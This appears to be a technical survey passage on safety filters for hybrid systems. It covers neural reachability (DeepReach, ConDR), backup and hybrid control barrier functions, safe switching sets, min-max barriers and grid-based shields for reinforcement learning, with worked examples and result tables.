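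DeepReach, which Bansal and Tomlin introduced in 2021, replaces the grid with a neural network that takes the state and the remaining time $\tau$ as inputs. Training picks random points and reduces the amount by which the network violates the variational inequality there, so it needs no examples of the true value function. According to *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026), memory and training computation depend mainly on how complicated the value function is, and less on the number of state variables. *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026) extends the approach to systems with no known formula for the best input and worst disturbance, by solving for them numerically during training.

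The network changes what the result guarantees. Let

$$r = \frac{\partial V}{\partial \tau} - \max_u\min_d\nabla V\cdot f$$

be its error in the equation. A positive $r$ can push the learned value above the true one, so that an unsafe state appears safe. A negative $r$ only makes the unsafe set too large. DeepReach penalises both equally. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, change the training so that errors fall mostly on the safe side. They write the value as

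$$V_\theta(\tau,x) = l(x) - \tau\,\mathrm{softplus}(\mathrm{NN}_\theta(\tau,x)),$$

which never exceeds $l$ because the softplus function is always positive. They also train $r$ towards $-\epsilon$ instead of zero. An additional penalty stops the network from declaring every state unsafe, which it did when they left that penalty out.

The exact solution of the shifted problem provably never classifies an unsafe state as safe, and it lies at most $\epsilon\tau$ below the true value. A trained network only approximates that solution. If $r \le \delta$ held at every state and time, the states with $V_\theta \le \delta T$ would include every unsafe one. Givens and colleagues estimate $\delta$ from 200,000 random points, which supports the bound on 99% of the sampled region with 99.9% confidence. The remaining 1% may lie anywhere, including along the boundary of the safe set.

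In a simulated chase between two aircraft with six states, DeepReach called 1.23% of the unsafe states safe, and ConDR 0.06%. The team then used both networks as safety filters and counted how many runs ended in a collision:

| System | States | No filter | DeepReach | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft, relative coordinates | 3 | 26.5% | 8.3% | 4.7% |
| Two aircraft, absolute coordinates | 6 | 18.2% | 11.8% | 9.6% |
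| Three cooperating vehicles | 9 | 15.5% | 12.6% | 4.2% |
| Quadrotor | 13 | 8.5% | 8.1% | 5.2% |

Some of these runs may have started in states from which no controller could avoid a collision. But the six-state aircraft collided in 2.1% to 7.8% of runs with ConDR even when the team used only starts it had verified as safe. An exact value function and continuous control would have prevented all of these collisions.

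*Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) goes further than sampling by certifying a bound on the error of the learned value function. This bound can be used to derive one set that contains the true reachable set and another that lies inside it.

Reinforcement learning can also estimate a reachability value without a model, by training the critic to predict the largest violation along a trajectory instead of a sum of costs. Ganai and colleagues list results with up to 112 state dimensions, based on lidar readings. They consider it an open challenge to check that such approximations preserve the safety guarantee.

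All four of ConDR's test systems are smooth, and its proofs assume a single set of equations with a unique solution. Borquez and colleagues leave learned value functions for hybrid systems to future work. Smooth networks would again blur any jumps in the value function, such as the one at grazing contact. Training would also have to compare values across each reset, so an error in one mode could spread to the others.

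### Searching for a safe plan while the machine runs

A predictive safety filter plans ahead at each decision instead of computing the whole safe set. It looks for a sequence of inputs that starts as close as possible to the learned controller's proposal, keeps the predicted states in the constraint set and brings them into a small set that engineers have already proved safe. The machine applies the first input, and the filter searches again. If it finds no new plan, the machine can safely follow the rest of the old one, provided the model is right.

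In a hybrid system, the filter also has to decide which mode is active at each step. With $m$ modes and $N$ steps there are up to $m^N$ mode sequences, so three modes and 20 steps give about 3.5 billion. The equations and resets may rule out most of them, but the program has to work that out before the next decision is due.

The usual approach applies to piecewise affine systems, which have linear equations with a constant term in each of several regions:

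$$\dot x = A_i x + B_i u + c_i \quad\text{when } (x,u) \text{ lies in region } i.$$

A variable $\Delta_i$, which is either 0 or 1, marks the active region at each step, and exactly one of these variables is 1. The program writes the conditions for region $i$ as

$$\Psi_i^{(x)} x + \Psi_i^{(u)} u \ \le\ \psi_i + \overline{M}_i(1-\Delta_i).$$

If $\Delta_i = 1$, the state and input must lie in the region. If $\Delta_i = 0$, the constant $\overline{M}_i$ is large enough that the condition excludes nothing. The result is a mixed-integer program, and its solver can discard many mode sequences at once by proving that none of them contains a better plan. In the worst case, the solving time still grows exponentially with the number of 0-or-1 variables, which is $pN$ for $p$ regions and $N$ steps, or 200 for 10 regions and 20 steps.

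### A backup controller instead of a search

He, Alan and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive control barrier functions for piecewise affine systems with non-smooth constraints*, avoid most of this search by fixing the plan in advance. Their filter, developed mainly at TU Delft, needs a backup controller and a small set that the backup controller keeps forward invariant. From the current state $x$, the filter simulates the backup controller for a time $T$ and computes

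$$h(x) = \min\Big\{\min_{\tau\in[0,T]} h_X(\phi_b(x,\tau)),\ \ h_b(\phi_b(x,T))\Big\}.$$

Here $\phi_b(x,\tau)$ is the state after $\tau$ seconds, $h_X$ is non-negative on the constraint set, and $h_b$ is non-negative on the small safe set. If $h(x) \ge 0$, the backup controller can bring the system back without breaking a constraint. For a vehicle approaching a wall, with full braking as the backup, the smallest predicted distance is $d - v^2/2$. This is the same barrier function as before, obtained without deriving the formula by hand.

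The machine doesn't actually carry out the backup plan. The filter applies the input closest to the learned controller's proposal that keeps the backup plan available, which requires

$$\partial h_X\, Q\, f(x,u) \ \ge\ -\alpha\big(h_X(\phi_b(x,\tau))\big) \quad\text{for all } \tau\in[0,T],$$

and a similar condition on $h_b$ at the end. The matrix $Q$ describes how the predicted state changes with the current one, and $\partial h_X$ is the gradient of the constraint. Only the present velocity $f(x,u)$ depends on the input that the filter chooses, so the program needs at most $p$ variables with values 0 or 1, however long the prediction.

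Earlier filters of this type for continuous-time systems required smooth dynamics and constraints, because otherwise $Q$ and $\partial h_X$ may not exist. He and colleagues replace these derivatives with generalised Clarke derivatives, which are sets containing all limits of nearby derivatives and all weighted averages of those limits. The input must satisfy the condition for every element of these sets. In one of their examples, a pendulum leans against a springy wall on one side of the upright position. In suitable units, its angular acceleration changes with the angle at a rate of 10 on the free side and 8 on the wall side. If the pendulum rests exactly upright, the predicted trajectory stays on the boundary between the two sides, and $Q$ has several possible values. If the trajectory only crosses the boundary, $Q$ has a single value.

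They prove that the backup input always satisfies the conditions, so the filter always has a solution when the system starts from a state with $h \ge 0$. They also prove that the system then stays in the set where $h \ge 0$, if the filter's output varies regularly enough with the state. The filter checks its conditions only at a finite number of predicted times, so it adds a margin to cover the times in between. If the mode depends on the input as well as the state, the filter's output may jump, and the proof needs a stronger condition that covers every velocity in Filippov's definition.

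The theorems assume that neighbouring modes have the same velocity at their shared boundary. The springy wall meets this assumption because its force starts from zero, but a rigid wall or dry friction does not. The method therefore handles systems with kinks but not impacts. A designer also still has to find the backup controller and its safe set.

To save time, the filter can search only along the line between the backup input and the proposed one, $u = \pi_b + \lambda(\pi_r - \pi_b)$, and use a formula to find the largest permissible $\lambda$. The result is still safe under the same kind of regularity assumption, though it may differ more from the learned controller's proposal than necessary. *Learning-based control under constraints* (He, 2026) also presents a filter for piecewise affine systems that uses only algebra and comparisons, because solving a mixed-integer program at every step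 removes much of a learned controller's speed advantage.

### Planning when the number of jumps is unknown

Model predictive control uses the same kind of online planning to control the machine directly instead of filtering another controller's inputs. Sanfelice and Altın extend it to systems whose states jump. Their planner chooses inputs for both the flow and the jumps. It must allow for an unknown number of jumps, because trajectories from nearby states can jump at very different times.

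A fixed horizon fails even for the bouncing ball. Suppose the goal is to bring the ball to rest and every plan must last $T$ seconds and contain $J$ jumps. In the model, a ball at rest can no longer flow, so no plan with $T > 0$ can keep it at rest. If $T = 0$, no plan exists for a ball in the air because it needs time to fall. Sanfelice and Altın therefore let a plan end at any combination of time and jump count in a given set. In one version, a plan ends after $\delta N$ seconds or $N$ jumps, whichever comes first. The machine follows the plan for part of that horizon, measures its state and plans again.

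State limits become part of the flow and jump sets, so every plan satisfies them. Under further conditions, including a suitable set of final states and a matching cost function, the theory guarantees that a feasible plan always remains available and that the system converges to its target. It assumes a known model and an exact solution to each optimisation problem. It covers impacts in principle, but provides no method for solving these problems before the next decision.

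### Provably safe reinforcement learning still assumes smooth motion

Backup plans can also be part of training. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, first train a backup policy to bring the system quickly and safely into a small region where a simple linear controller is provably safe. They don't have to certify the backup policy, because the filter simulates it from the current state and relies on it only if the simulation succeeds. A second policy then learns the task with the filter as its last layer, so it learns to account for the filter's corrections. On a lane-keeping task and a looping manoeuvre with a ten-state quadrotor, they report no safety violations and higher rewards than every method they compared it with.

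The guarantee assumes known, deterministic dynamics that are locally Lipschitz and linear in the input. This excludes impacts, as well as the wind or model error that the reachability game allows for. The filter must compute how the predicted trajectory changes with the current state. When the prediction includes an impact, this computation requires a saltation matrix, which does not exist at a grazing contact. The first policy could still be trained in a simulator to recover from impacts, but the existing proof would not cover the filter that relies on that policy.

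## Barrier functions for systems that jump or switch

Value functions stored on grids become too large beyond about six state variables, and a predictive filter has to simulate or search at every decision. Once found, a barrier function $h$ avoids both problems because the filter only evaluates $h$ and its gradient at the current state. The barrier condition for smooth systems limits how fast $h$ can fall while the system flows. A hybrid system also needs a condition on how a jump can change $h$.

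### One condition for the flow and one for the jumps

A hybrid control barrier function, as Lindemann and colleagues define it, satisfies two conditions. With the flow map $F$ and the jump map $G$ from the standard form of a hybrid system, they are

$$\sup_{u}\ \nabla h(x)^\top F(x,u)\ \ge\ -\alpha(h(x))\ \text{ during flow}, \qquad \sup_{u}\ h(G(x,u))\ \ge\ 0\ \text{ at jumps}.$$

The first condition is the usual limit on the rate of change of $h$. The second requires only that some available input give $h \ge 0$ after the jump, however much the jump lowers $h$. If the controller has no influence at the jump, as when a foot strikes the ground, the reset map itself must give $h \ge 0$.

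Their example is a bouncing ball with two artificial controls. A controllable wind pushes the ball in flight, and the floor sends it back up at a controllable multiple of its impact speed. If the speed must not exceed 2 m/s, $h = 4 - v^2$ can serve as the barrier function. When the ball falls at 1.9 m/s, $h = 0.39$, and with $\alpha(h) = h$ the flow condition requires the wind to supply an upward acceleration of at least 9.71 m/s², which cancels almost all of gravity. If the ball hits the floor at that speed, the jump condition limits the multiple to 1.05. A nominal controller that uses 1.2 would send the ball up at 2.28 m/s, which is above the limit.

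The proof of invariance is by induction over flow periods. If $h \ge 0$ at the start, the comparison argument for smooth systems shows that $h$ stays non-negative until the first jump. Both $h$ and the trajectory are continuous during flow, so $h$ is still non-negative when the jump begins. The jump condition ensures that $h$ is non-negative just afterwards, and the argument repeats for the next flow period. If the set where $h \ge 0$ is also bounded, and the system can flow or jump from every state in it, the trajectory cannot end. It can still make infinitely many jumps in finite time (Zeno behaviour), and like all inductions over events, the proof does not cover times after those jumps accumulate.

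The jump condition is harder to enforce than the flow condition. During flow, the filter solves the same quadratic program as on a smooth system. At a jump, the input passes through the reset map and then through $h$, which may be a neural network, so the condition is generally not linear in the input. For the ball, Lindemann and colleagues use a line search that shrinks the input by 5% at a time until the predicted state after the jump is acceptable.

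### Learning the function from safe demonstrations

Writing down $h$ is harder for a walking robot than for the ball, so Lindemann and colleagues learn it from recordings of an expert controller that behaves safely. Each recording contains states $x_i$ and the inputs $u_i$ that the controller applied. All points within a small distance $\epsilon$ of the recorded states form a region $\mathcal{D}$, which must lie inside the constraint set. The method then samples states from a thin ring around $\mathcal{D}$ and treats them as unsafe, without the robot having to visit them.

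Training looks for a function that satisfies four kinds of constraint:

$$h(x_i) \ge \gamma_{\text{safe}}\ \text{ at recorded states}, \qquad h(x_i) \le -\gamma_{\text{unsafe}}\ \text{ on the ring},$$

$$\nabla h(x_i)^\top F(x_i,u_i) + \alpha(h(x_i)) \ge \gamma_{\text{flow}}, \qquad h(G(x_i,u_i)) \ge \gamma_{\text{jump}}.$$

The last two use the expert's own input. If that input satisfies the condition, the best available input does too.

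The margins $\gamma$ extend the constraints from the samples to the states between them. Let every state on the ring lie within $\bar\epsilon$ of a sample, and let $h$ change by at most $L$ per unit of distance near each sample. For a state $x$ near the sample $x_i$,

$$h(x) \le h(x_i) + L\bar\epsilon \le -\gamma_{\text{unsafe}} + L\bar\epsilon,$$

which is negative if $\bar\epsilon < \gamma_{\text{unsafe}}/L$. The certified set therefore cannot reach the ring, and it stays inside $\mathcal{D}$. The same argument extends the flow and jump conditions, with $L$ now the rate at which the left side of each condition can change. In the ball experiment, the ring samples were 0.01 apart and the margin was 0.075, so the slope of $h$ had to stay below 7.5.

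These requirements conflict. A larger margin makes $h$ steeper, because $h$ has to fall further between the recorded states and the ring. A steeper $h$ requires denser samples, and the constraints may then have no solution. Lindemann and colleagues therefore allow the first constraint to apply to only some of the recorded states, which makes the certified set smaller.

The number of recordings needed for dense coverage grows rapidly with dimension. A grid with a spacing of 0.02 has 2,500 points per unit square and 6.25 million per four-dimensional unit hypercube. With sparser recordings, the balls must either grow, which requires larger margins or a flatter function, or leave gaps that no invariant set can extend across.

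The theorem applies to a function that meets every constraint exactly, but training a neural network only minimises a weighted sum of the amounts by which it misses each constraint. The result can be a compromise that violates some of them. Engineers therefore have to check the conditions after training, including the bounds on the slopes. Computing a network's exact slope bound is NP-hard. The flow condition needs a bound on the slope of the network's gradient, and the paper reports no general method for this except sampling, which doesn't give the proven bound the theorem requires.

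### The ball and the compass-gait walker

For the ball, the team trained a network with two hidden layers of 64 units on 5,000 safe and 4,560 unsafe samples. They then ran the filter for 2.25 seconds, with the ball starting at a height of 0.2 metres and a downward speed of 1.9 m/s. The nominal controller was set up to follow a path that breaks the speed limit and to amplify each bounce. The filter kept the ball inside the learned set in flight and at the impact, although it was slightly more conservative than a filter with the exact $h = 4 - v^2$.

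The team also checked the theorem's conditions at the data points:

| Condition | Share of points that satisfy it |
|---|---|
| $h$ has its positive margin at safe points | 95.38% |
| $h$ has its negative margin on the ring | 96.6% |
| Flow condition with margin | 100% |
| Jump condition with margin | 100% |
| Ring samples dense enough | 100% |
| Safe samples dense enough to extend the sign of $h$ | 98.81% |
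| Safe samples dense enough to extend the flow and jump conditions | 98.74% |

A shortfall in the first row is harmless if it only shrinks the certified set. The second row matters more because about 155 ring samples lack the margin that the covering argument uses. The shortfall in the last row means that the flow or jump condition may fail between samples in parts of the region. The team also estimated each slope bound from the gradient at the sample, which can miss a steeper slope nearby. The filter therefore worked in a test, but the experiment doesn't establish the guarantee that the theorem describes.

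The compass-gait walker is harder. It has four state variables, the angle and angular velocity of each leg, and it walks down a slope of about 3 degrees with motors at the hip and the standing ankle. The expert was an energy-based controller. The team recorded 500 runs of 7.5 seconds each, varying the initial state of the swing leg but not that of the standing leg. These runs give up to 375,000 states, far too few to cover the four-dimensional state space densely.

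Sampling a ring around these data is also difficult, so the team labelled recorded states with few neighbours as unsafe, even though these states come from successful walks. Mislabelling safe states makes the filter more cautious. But the chosen states may not surround the region on all sides, so they do not replace the dense ring that the theorem requires.

Without motor torque, the walker fell from the starting state shown in the paper, but with the learned filter it kept walking. Across many initial states of the swing leg, the filter succeeded over a region similar to the expert's, and also from some states where the expert failed. Success meant taking eight steps, which is a much weaker result than staying upright indefinitely. The training curves show that the network never satisfied all the constraints at once.

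Both experiments use exact equations for the flow and the reset. If a real foot strike removes less momentum than the model predicts, the predicted value of $h$ after the jump is wrong, and nothing in the data would reveal the error. Lindemann and colleagues leave friction to future work.

### Why one barrier per mode is not enough

Engineers often have a good barrier function for each mode of a machine, but using each one only in its own mode can still fail. Suppose a car leaves a dry road, where it can brake at 8 m/s², for ice, where it can brake at 2 m/s². An obstacle stands 25 metres past the edge of the ice. The dry-road barrier assumes dry-road braking all the way, so at a distance $D$ from the obstacle it allows any speed with $v^2 \le 16D$, which is up to 20 m/s at the edge of the ice. On the ice, the car can stop in time only if $v^2 \le 4D$, which limits its speed at the edge to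 10 m/s. A car that enters the ice at 20 m/s has satisfied the dry-road barrier up to that point, but it hits the obstacle at 17.3 m/s even with full braking.

The car has to slow down while it is still on the dry road. Full braking there over $d$ metres lowers $v^2$ by $16d$, so the correct limit $d$ metres before the ice is

$$v^2 \le 100 + 16d.$$

At 20 m/s, the car must start braking 18.75 metres before the ice.

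The jump condition detects the same problem if the mode is part of the state. Driving onto the ice is then a jump that changes only the mode. The ice barrier must be non-negative after every crossing that the dry-road barrier allows, but it is negative for crossings at speeds between 10 and 20 m/s.

A single barrier for both surfaces would also be safe, but it may be too cautious. If it used the braking rate for ice everywhere, the limit before the ice would be $v^2 \le 100 + 4d$. Fifty metres before the ice, this allows 17.3 m/s, whereas the refined limit allows 30 m/s.

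### Safe switching sets

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Local Control Barrier Functions for Hybrid Systems*, automate the refinement. They start with a barrier function for each mode $q$, whose safe set is $C_q$. For a switch from $q$ to $q'$, they define the safe switching set

$$S_{q,q'} = \text{Guard}(q,q') \cap C_q \cap C_{q'}.$$

For the car, the safe switching set contains the crossings at up to 10 m/s. The other crossings that the dry-road barrier allows form the unsafe switching set. The method treats that set as another obstacle in mode $q$ and computes a new safe set that avoids it.

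An earlier version first computed all the states from which an unsafe switch was unavoidable. Yang and colleagues prove that this step is unnecessary. The new safe set cannot contain such states, since a system starting from one could not stay in the set.

The new safe set comes from a Hamilton-Jacobi equation, which a neural network solves approximately, as in DeepReach. Training starts from the existing barrier rather than the bare constraint, because the barrier is usually closer to the solution. The network uses sine activations, which help it represent both the values and the gradients that the filter needs.

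The order of refinement depends on how the modes connect. If the system never returns to an earlier mode, the method starts with the last mode and works backward, refining each mode at most once. If the modes form a cycle, a change in one safe set can require a change in the previous one, and refinement may never finish. Yang and colleagues leave the general case open. For a task with a fixed sequence of modes, such as one lap of a track, they treat each repeated visit as a new mode, which removes the cycle.

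They tested the method in two simulations. In the first, a car follows another across three surfaces with different friction and must keep a distance proportional to its speed. They trained two networks in about 1.5 hours, using 65,000 states, 25,000 of them near the surface changes. They compared one network with an exact grid solution. The network classified less than 0.1% of the unsafe volume as safe and less than 12% of the safe volume as unsafe.

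The second simulation is a small racing car with seven state variables on a track with changing friction. That is too many for the grid method. The cost in the first simulation penalises deviations from the desired speed and following distance, so lower is better in both columns:

| Method | Car-following cost | Lap time | Computation per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive control | 201.2 | 34.3 s | 170 ms and 720 ms |
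| Refined barriers, exact | 228.6 | not feasible | 5.7 ms |
| Refined barriers, neural | 236.2 | 42.4 s | 5.7 ms and 8.0 ms |
| One barrier for all modes | 329.7 | 69.2 s | 5.6 ms and 8.4 ms |
| Original barrier in each mode | 250.7, unsafe | unsafe | 5.7 ms and 8.2 ms |

Predictive control performed best but took 0.7 seconds per decision, which is too slow for a racing car. The neural barriers performed somewhat worse, but their computation was about 30 times faster in the first simulation and 90 times faster in the second. They also performed much better than the single barrier. The original barriers failed in both simulations, much as the dry-road barrier does in the example.

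Yang and colleagues give no guarantee for the trained network and list one as future work. Even a small misclassified volume can matter if it lies along the boundary of the safe set. The method also covers only switched systems, whose continuous state does not jump. In a system with impacts, a switch would be safe only if the reset mapped the state into $C_{q'}$.

The controller also needs an accurate location for the mode change. Suppose the ice begins 5 metres earlier than the map shows, and the car follows the refined limit exactly. It reaches the real edge, 30 metres from the obstacle, at 13.4 m/s and hits the obstacle at 7.7 m/s.

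### When the model of a mode is wrong

An error in a mode's friction undermines its barrier just as an error in the map does. *Learning Piecewise Residuals of Control Barrier Functions for Safety of Switching Systems* (Aali and Liu, 2024) uses data to correct for such errors. It uses one approximate model for all modes and learns, separately for each mode, the difference between the true and predicted rates of change of $h$. This difference is a single number for each state and input, so it is easier to learn than the full dynamics.

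For the car, let $h = 4D - v^2$. At 10 m/s on ice with full braking, a dry-road model predicts that $h$ grows by 120 per second, but it actually stays constant. Aali and Liu's method would learn the correction of −120 from recorded motion on ice. It represents each correction by a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates its own uncertainty. The filter requires the barrier condition to hold with a chosen probability. The optimisation problem is still convex, and Aali and Liu derive conditions under which it has a solution.

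The method needs recordings from every mode, so the car must already have driven on ice. It also assumes that a barrier designed for the approximate model is valid for the real system, and that the state does not jump. Measurements around a switch need care because the method estimates the rate of $h$ from two successive samples. If the car enters the ice between them, the estimate mixes data from both surfaces.

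### Barriers with kinks

The refined limits for the car fit into one function,

$$h = 100 + \max(16d,\ 4d) - v^2,$$

where $d$ is negative once the car is on the ice. This function has a kink at the edge of the ice. Kinks also arise whenever a designer combines several limits. The minimum of several functions is non-negative where all of them are, so it describes a system that must respect every limit. The maximum is non-negative where at least one of them is. It suits an obstacle that a vehicle may pass on either side.

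For a minimum or maximum of smooth functions, the generalised gradient at a kink consists of weighted averages of the gradients of the active functions, meaning those that tie for the minimum or maximum there. A cautious test requires the barrier condition to hold for every active function.

The earlier vehicle in the narrowing channel fails this test, as it should. Its barrier $y - 2|x|$ is the minimum of $y - 2x$ and $y + 2x$, and both pieces are active on the centre line. Steering to either side raises one piece by 1 per second but lowers the other by 3. With $\alpha(h) = \alpha h$, neither direction passes the test once $h$ is below $3/\alpha$.

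The test can also reject a safe system. When the car enters the ice at 10 m/s under full braking, the dry-road piece $100 + 16d - v^2$ falls by 120 per second. This decrease is harmless because the car crosses the edge in an instant and the dry-road piece then no longer applies. Making the mode part of the state avoids the false rejection, because each mode then has its own smooth function and the jump condition covers the crossing.

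Kamali, Berger and Sankaranarayanan (2025), in *Synthesizing Min-Max Control Barrier Functions For Switched Affine Systems*, construct barriers with kinks automatically. In their systems, the controller's only decision is which mode to use, and each mode has linear equations with a constant term, $\dot x = A_l x + b_l$. A switching converter is an example. Their barriers are minima or maxima of a few linear functions $h_i$, again with constant terms. (They use the opposite sign, so their minimum is a maximum here.) At every state with $h \ge 0$, there must be one mode $l$ for which every active piece satisfies

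$$\nabla h_i^\top (A_l x + b_l) > -\lambda h_i.$$

The same mode needs to satisfy the condition for every active piece. The controller chooses the mode that satisfies these conditions by the largest margin, measured by a score that varies continuously with the state. Where two modes tie, both satisfy the condition for every active piece, so any average of their velocities does too. The sliding motion from very fast switching therefore also stays in the safe set.

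The search for a barrier alternates between proposals and checks:

1. Propose coefficients for the linear functions.
2. Use linear and mixed-integer programs to look for a state that violates one of the conditions. If none exists, the barrier is valid.
3. Otherwise, create one branch for each choice of the mode that should handle this state and the piece that should be active there.
4. Add the corresponding constraints on the coefficients to each branch, and propose new coefficients from the middle of the remaining range.

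Each step removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining range, so the search always ends. Its worst-case length grows exponentially with the square of both the number of state variables and the number of pieces. Kamali and colleagues therefore keep the barriers simple, often with only two pieces, and cut off deep branches. Each barrier may certify only a small set, so they repeat the search from many starting points and take the union of the certified sets. The union is also safe, because a system that starts in any of the sets can follow that set's switching rule.

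They found 30 barriers for a two-mode converter in about 23 seconds, and seven for a vehicle model with six state variables and six modes in about 15 minutes. Step 2 covers every state, so these results, unlike those of a learned network, do not depend on the density of a data set. However, the proof applies only to linear modes without resets and to a controller that can switch at any instant. A real transistor has a limited switching rate, so it would need an additional margin.

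### Several barriers and a continuous filter

A filter can enforce several limits at once as separate constraints instead of combining them into one function with kinks. The racing car already needs this, since it has one network for the left wall and one for the right. Even if each constraint can be satisfied on its own, there may be no input that satisfies both.

In *Pointwise Optimal Feedback Laws for Hybrid Inclusions using Multiple Control Barrier Functions*, Montenegro, Sweatland and colleagues develop the theory for hybrid systems. A hybrid inclusion gives a set of possible velocities during flow and a set of possible states after each jump. The sets can represent uncertainty, and the barrier conditions must hold for every member. At each state, the filter chooses the input that minimizes an objective, such as distance from the learned controller's proposal, while satisfying all the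 conditions.

One example is a juggling machine, in which a moving floor must keep a ball's energy between two limits without knowing the coefficient of restitution. Suppose the ball arrives at 3 m/s and must leave at between 2 and 6 m/s. The floor must add at least 2 m/s in case the ball keeps none of its speed, and at most 3 m/s in case it keeps all of it. If the ball arrives at more than 4 m/s, no push is guaranteed to satisfy both limits, although either limit can still be satisfied on its own.

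Montenegro and colleagues prove that the safe set is forward invariant under any controller that satisfies the conditions, even a discontinuous one. The proof covers only trajectories that exist, and with a discontinuous controller, an arbitrarily small disturbance may still push the system out. They therefore also prove that the filter's output is unique and continuous under these conditions:

- The flow and jump sets are closed, and the inputs are bounded.
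- Each barrier constraint varies continuously with the state and the input.
- At every state, the admissible inputs form a convex set and the constraints are convex in the input.
- At every state, some admissible input satisfies the constraints strictly, with room to spare.
- The cost is continuous and strictly convex in the input.

The strict condition matters because the filter's output can jump where no input satisfies the constraint strictly. Suppose the constraint is $su \ge 0$, where $s$ is a state variable, and the learned controller always outputs $u = 1$. The filter leaves this input unchanged when $s$ is positive and changes it to 0 when $s$ is negative. The filter's output therefore jumps at $s = 0$, where $su = 0$ for every input, so all inputs satisfy the constraint but none satisfies it strictly.

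The juggling machine has such a state, which occurs when the ball is at the top of its flight with exactly the lowest permitted energy. A force changes the ball's energy at a rate proportional to the ball's velocity, which is zero at the top, so the constraint holds with equality for every force and the strict condition fails. Montenegro and colleagues simulated the machine with an uncertain coefficient of restitution, and the trajectory they show starting inside the safe set stays inside it.

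A continuous filter makes the closed loop well-posed if the model's flow and jump maps are also regular enough. The limit of a converging sequence of trajectories is then a trajectory, and the safe set remains stable under small disturbances.

Jirwankar and colleagues extend this theory to barriers with kinks and to curved state spaces, such as the circle of a pendulum's angles. The state space may also consist of separate pieces, one for each mode. Their flow condition needs to hold only in a region just outside the safe set, because a trajectory that leaves by flowing must pass through that region. The jump condition applies inside the set, since a jump can start there and land far away. They also require every jump to land where the system can flow or jump again.

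One approach requires the controller only to be measurable, not continuous, which admits controllers that switch abruptly, as in sliding-mode control. Under this weaker requirement, safety alone guarantees little, because a set counts as safe even if no trajectory starts in it. The approach therefore adds conditions under which trajectories exist and continue. At states where the system may either flow or jump, a controller with a single output must choose an input that satisfies both sets of constraints, and such an input may not exist.

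The theory assumes that a designer already has suitable barrier functions. For the pendulum, energy limits work because a suitable force can hold the energy constant during the swing and a coefficient of restitution of 1 preserves it at the wall. Suitable barriers are harder to find for most machines. Montenegro and colleagues leave to future work a systematic way to check that a proposed set of barriers has an acceptable input at every state.

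## Shields built from a finite grid of the state space

Somebody has to find a barrier function before a filter can use it. If the controller only chooses among a few fixed actions, engineers can instead divide the state space into small cells and compute a table, called a shield, of the actions that are safe in each cell. The learned controller may take any action that the shield allows.

### Hybrid Markov decision processes

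Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, compute shields for hybrid Markov decision processes. In this kind of model, the controller picks an action $a$ from a finite set once every period $P$. The action may change the state at once, and a hybrid system with random elements then runs until the next decision:

$$s \ \xrightarrow{\ \text{action } a\ }\ s' \ \xrightarrow{\ \text{flow and jumps for time } P\ }\ s''.$$

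The model also assigns a cost to each step, which the learner tries to keep low.

The main example is a bouncing ball that a player must keep in motion. Every 0.1 seconds, the player either hits the ball downwards or does nothing. A hit carries a penalty of 1 and works only if the ball is at least 4 metres up. The ball keeps a random 85% to 97% of its speed at each bounce. The player loses if the ball is within 1 centimetre of the floor and moving at 1 m/s or less.

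Using reinforcement learning alone, the team trained a policy with a penalty of 1,000 for losing the ball. They used Uppaal Stratego, a tool from Aalborg University that learns low-penalty strategies for such models. The policy needed about 48 hits in two minutes but could still lose the ball. Uppaal Stratego can also compute safe strategies for timed games, whose only continuous variables are clocks. In *Shielded AI for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt (2022) explains that this method does not extend to hybrid automata because the problem is undecidable for them, and develops the grid method as a substitute.

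### Deleting cells until each one left has a safe action

Like Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the computation treats safety as a game, but one played on cells. After the controller picks an action, the opponent picks any cell that this action can lead to, however unlikely the outcome. The steps are:

1. Divide the state space into cells of equal size.
2. For each cell and action, find every cell that the system can be in one period later.
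3. Delete all cells that contain an unsafe state.
4. Delete each cell in which every action can lead to a deleted cell.
5. Repeat step 4 until it deletes nothing more.
6. In each remaining cell, allow the actions that can lead only to remaining cells.

Suppose a vehicle drives towards a wall, and once per second its controller selects either coasting or braking. Braking immediately lowers the speed by 1 m/s, and the vehicle holds the new speed until the next decision. The grid cells are 1 metre wide, and the speed is always a whole number of metres per second.

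The first round deletes the cells from which the vehicle hits the wall within a second even if it brakes. At 2 m/s, that is the cell closest to the wall, because the vehicle slows to 1 m/s and still covers a metre. At 3 m/s, it is the closest two cells. In the second round, consider a vehicle at 3 m/s that is 2 to 3 metres away. If it coasts, it hits the wall. If it brakes, it arrives in the closest cell at 2 m/s, which the first round deleted. The second round therefore deletes this cell too, and the third round finds nothing to delete. The result is this shield:

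| Speed | 0–1 m | 1–2 m | 2–3 m | 3–4 m | 4–5 m | 5–6 m | 6–7 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | deleted | deleted | deleted | brake | brake | brake | either |
| 2 m/s | deleted | brake | brake | either | either | either | either |
| 1 m/s | brake | either | either | either | either | either | either |

Every remaining cell has at least one allowed action, and every allowed action leads to a remaining cell. By induction, the vehicle never hits the wall, whichever allowed actions the learner picks. The shield is also the most permissive one for this grid. Once the transitions are known, the deletion runs in time linear in the size of the game graph, as Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) note in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

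Larger cells make the shield more cautious. With cells 2 metres wide, the same procedure requires 4 metres instead of 3 at a speed of 3 m/s, because it has to allow for the worst position in each cell. If the cells are too large, this caution builds up from round to round until the procedure deletes every cell, even when the system is safe.

Like other discrete-time guarantees, the induction covers only the states at decision times. That is enough for the vehicle, which cannot pass through the wall and come back. For other systems, a designer can make failure permanent in the model, so that the next check detects any failure that occurred between decisions.

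### Finding where each action can lead

The second step is the hard one because it requires deciding whether any state in one cell can reach another cell within a period, which is a reachability problem for a hybrid system. Even for the ball, an exact answer may take doubly exponential time, and the problem becomes undecidable if the dynamics include trigonometric functions. A program therefore has to approximate, and the guarantee holds only if the approximation includes every reachable cell.

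Rigorous reachability software computes a set that contains every state the system can reach, and usually some that it can't. The extra states give the opponent moves that do not exist in reality, so the shield may be too cautious, but it is safe for the model.

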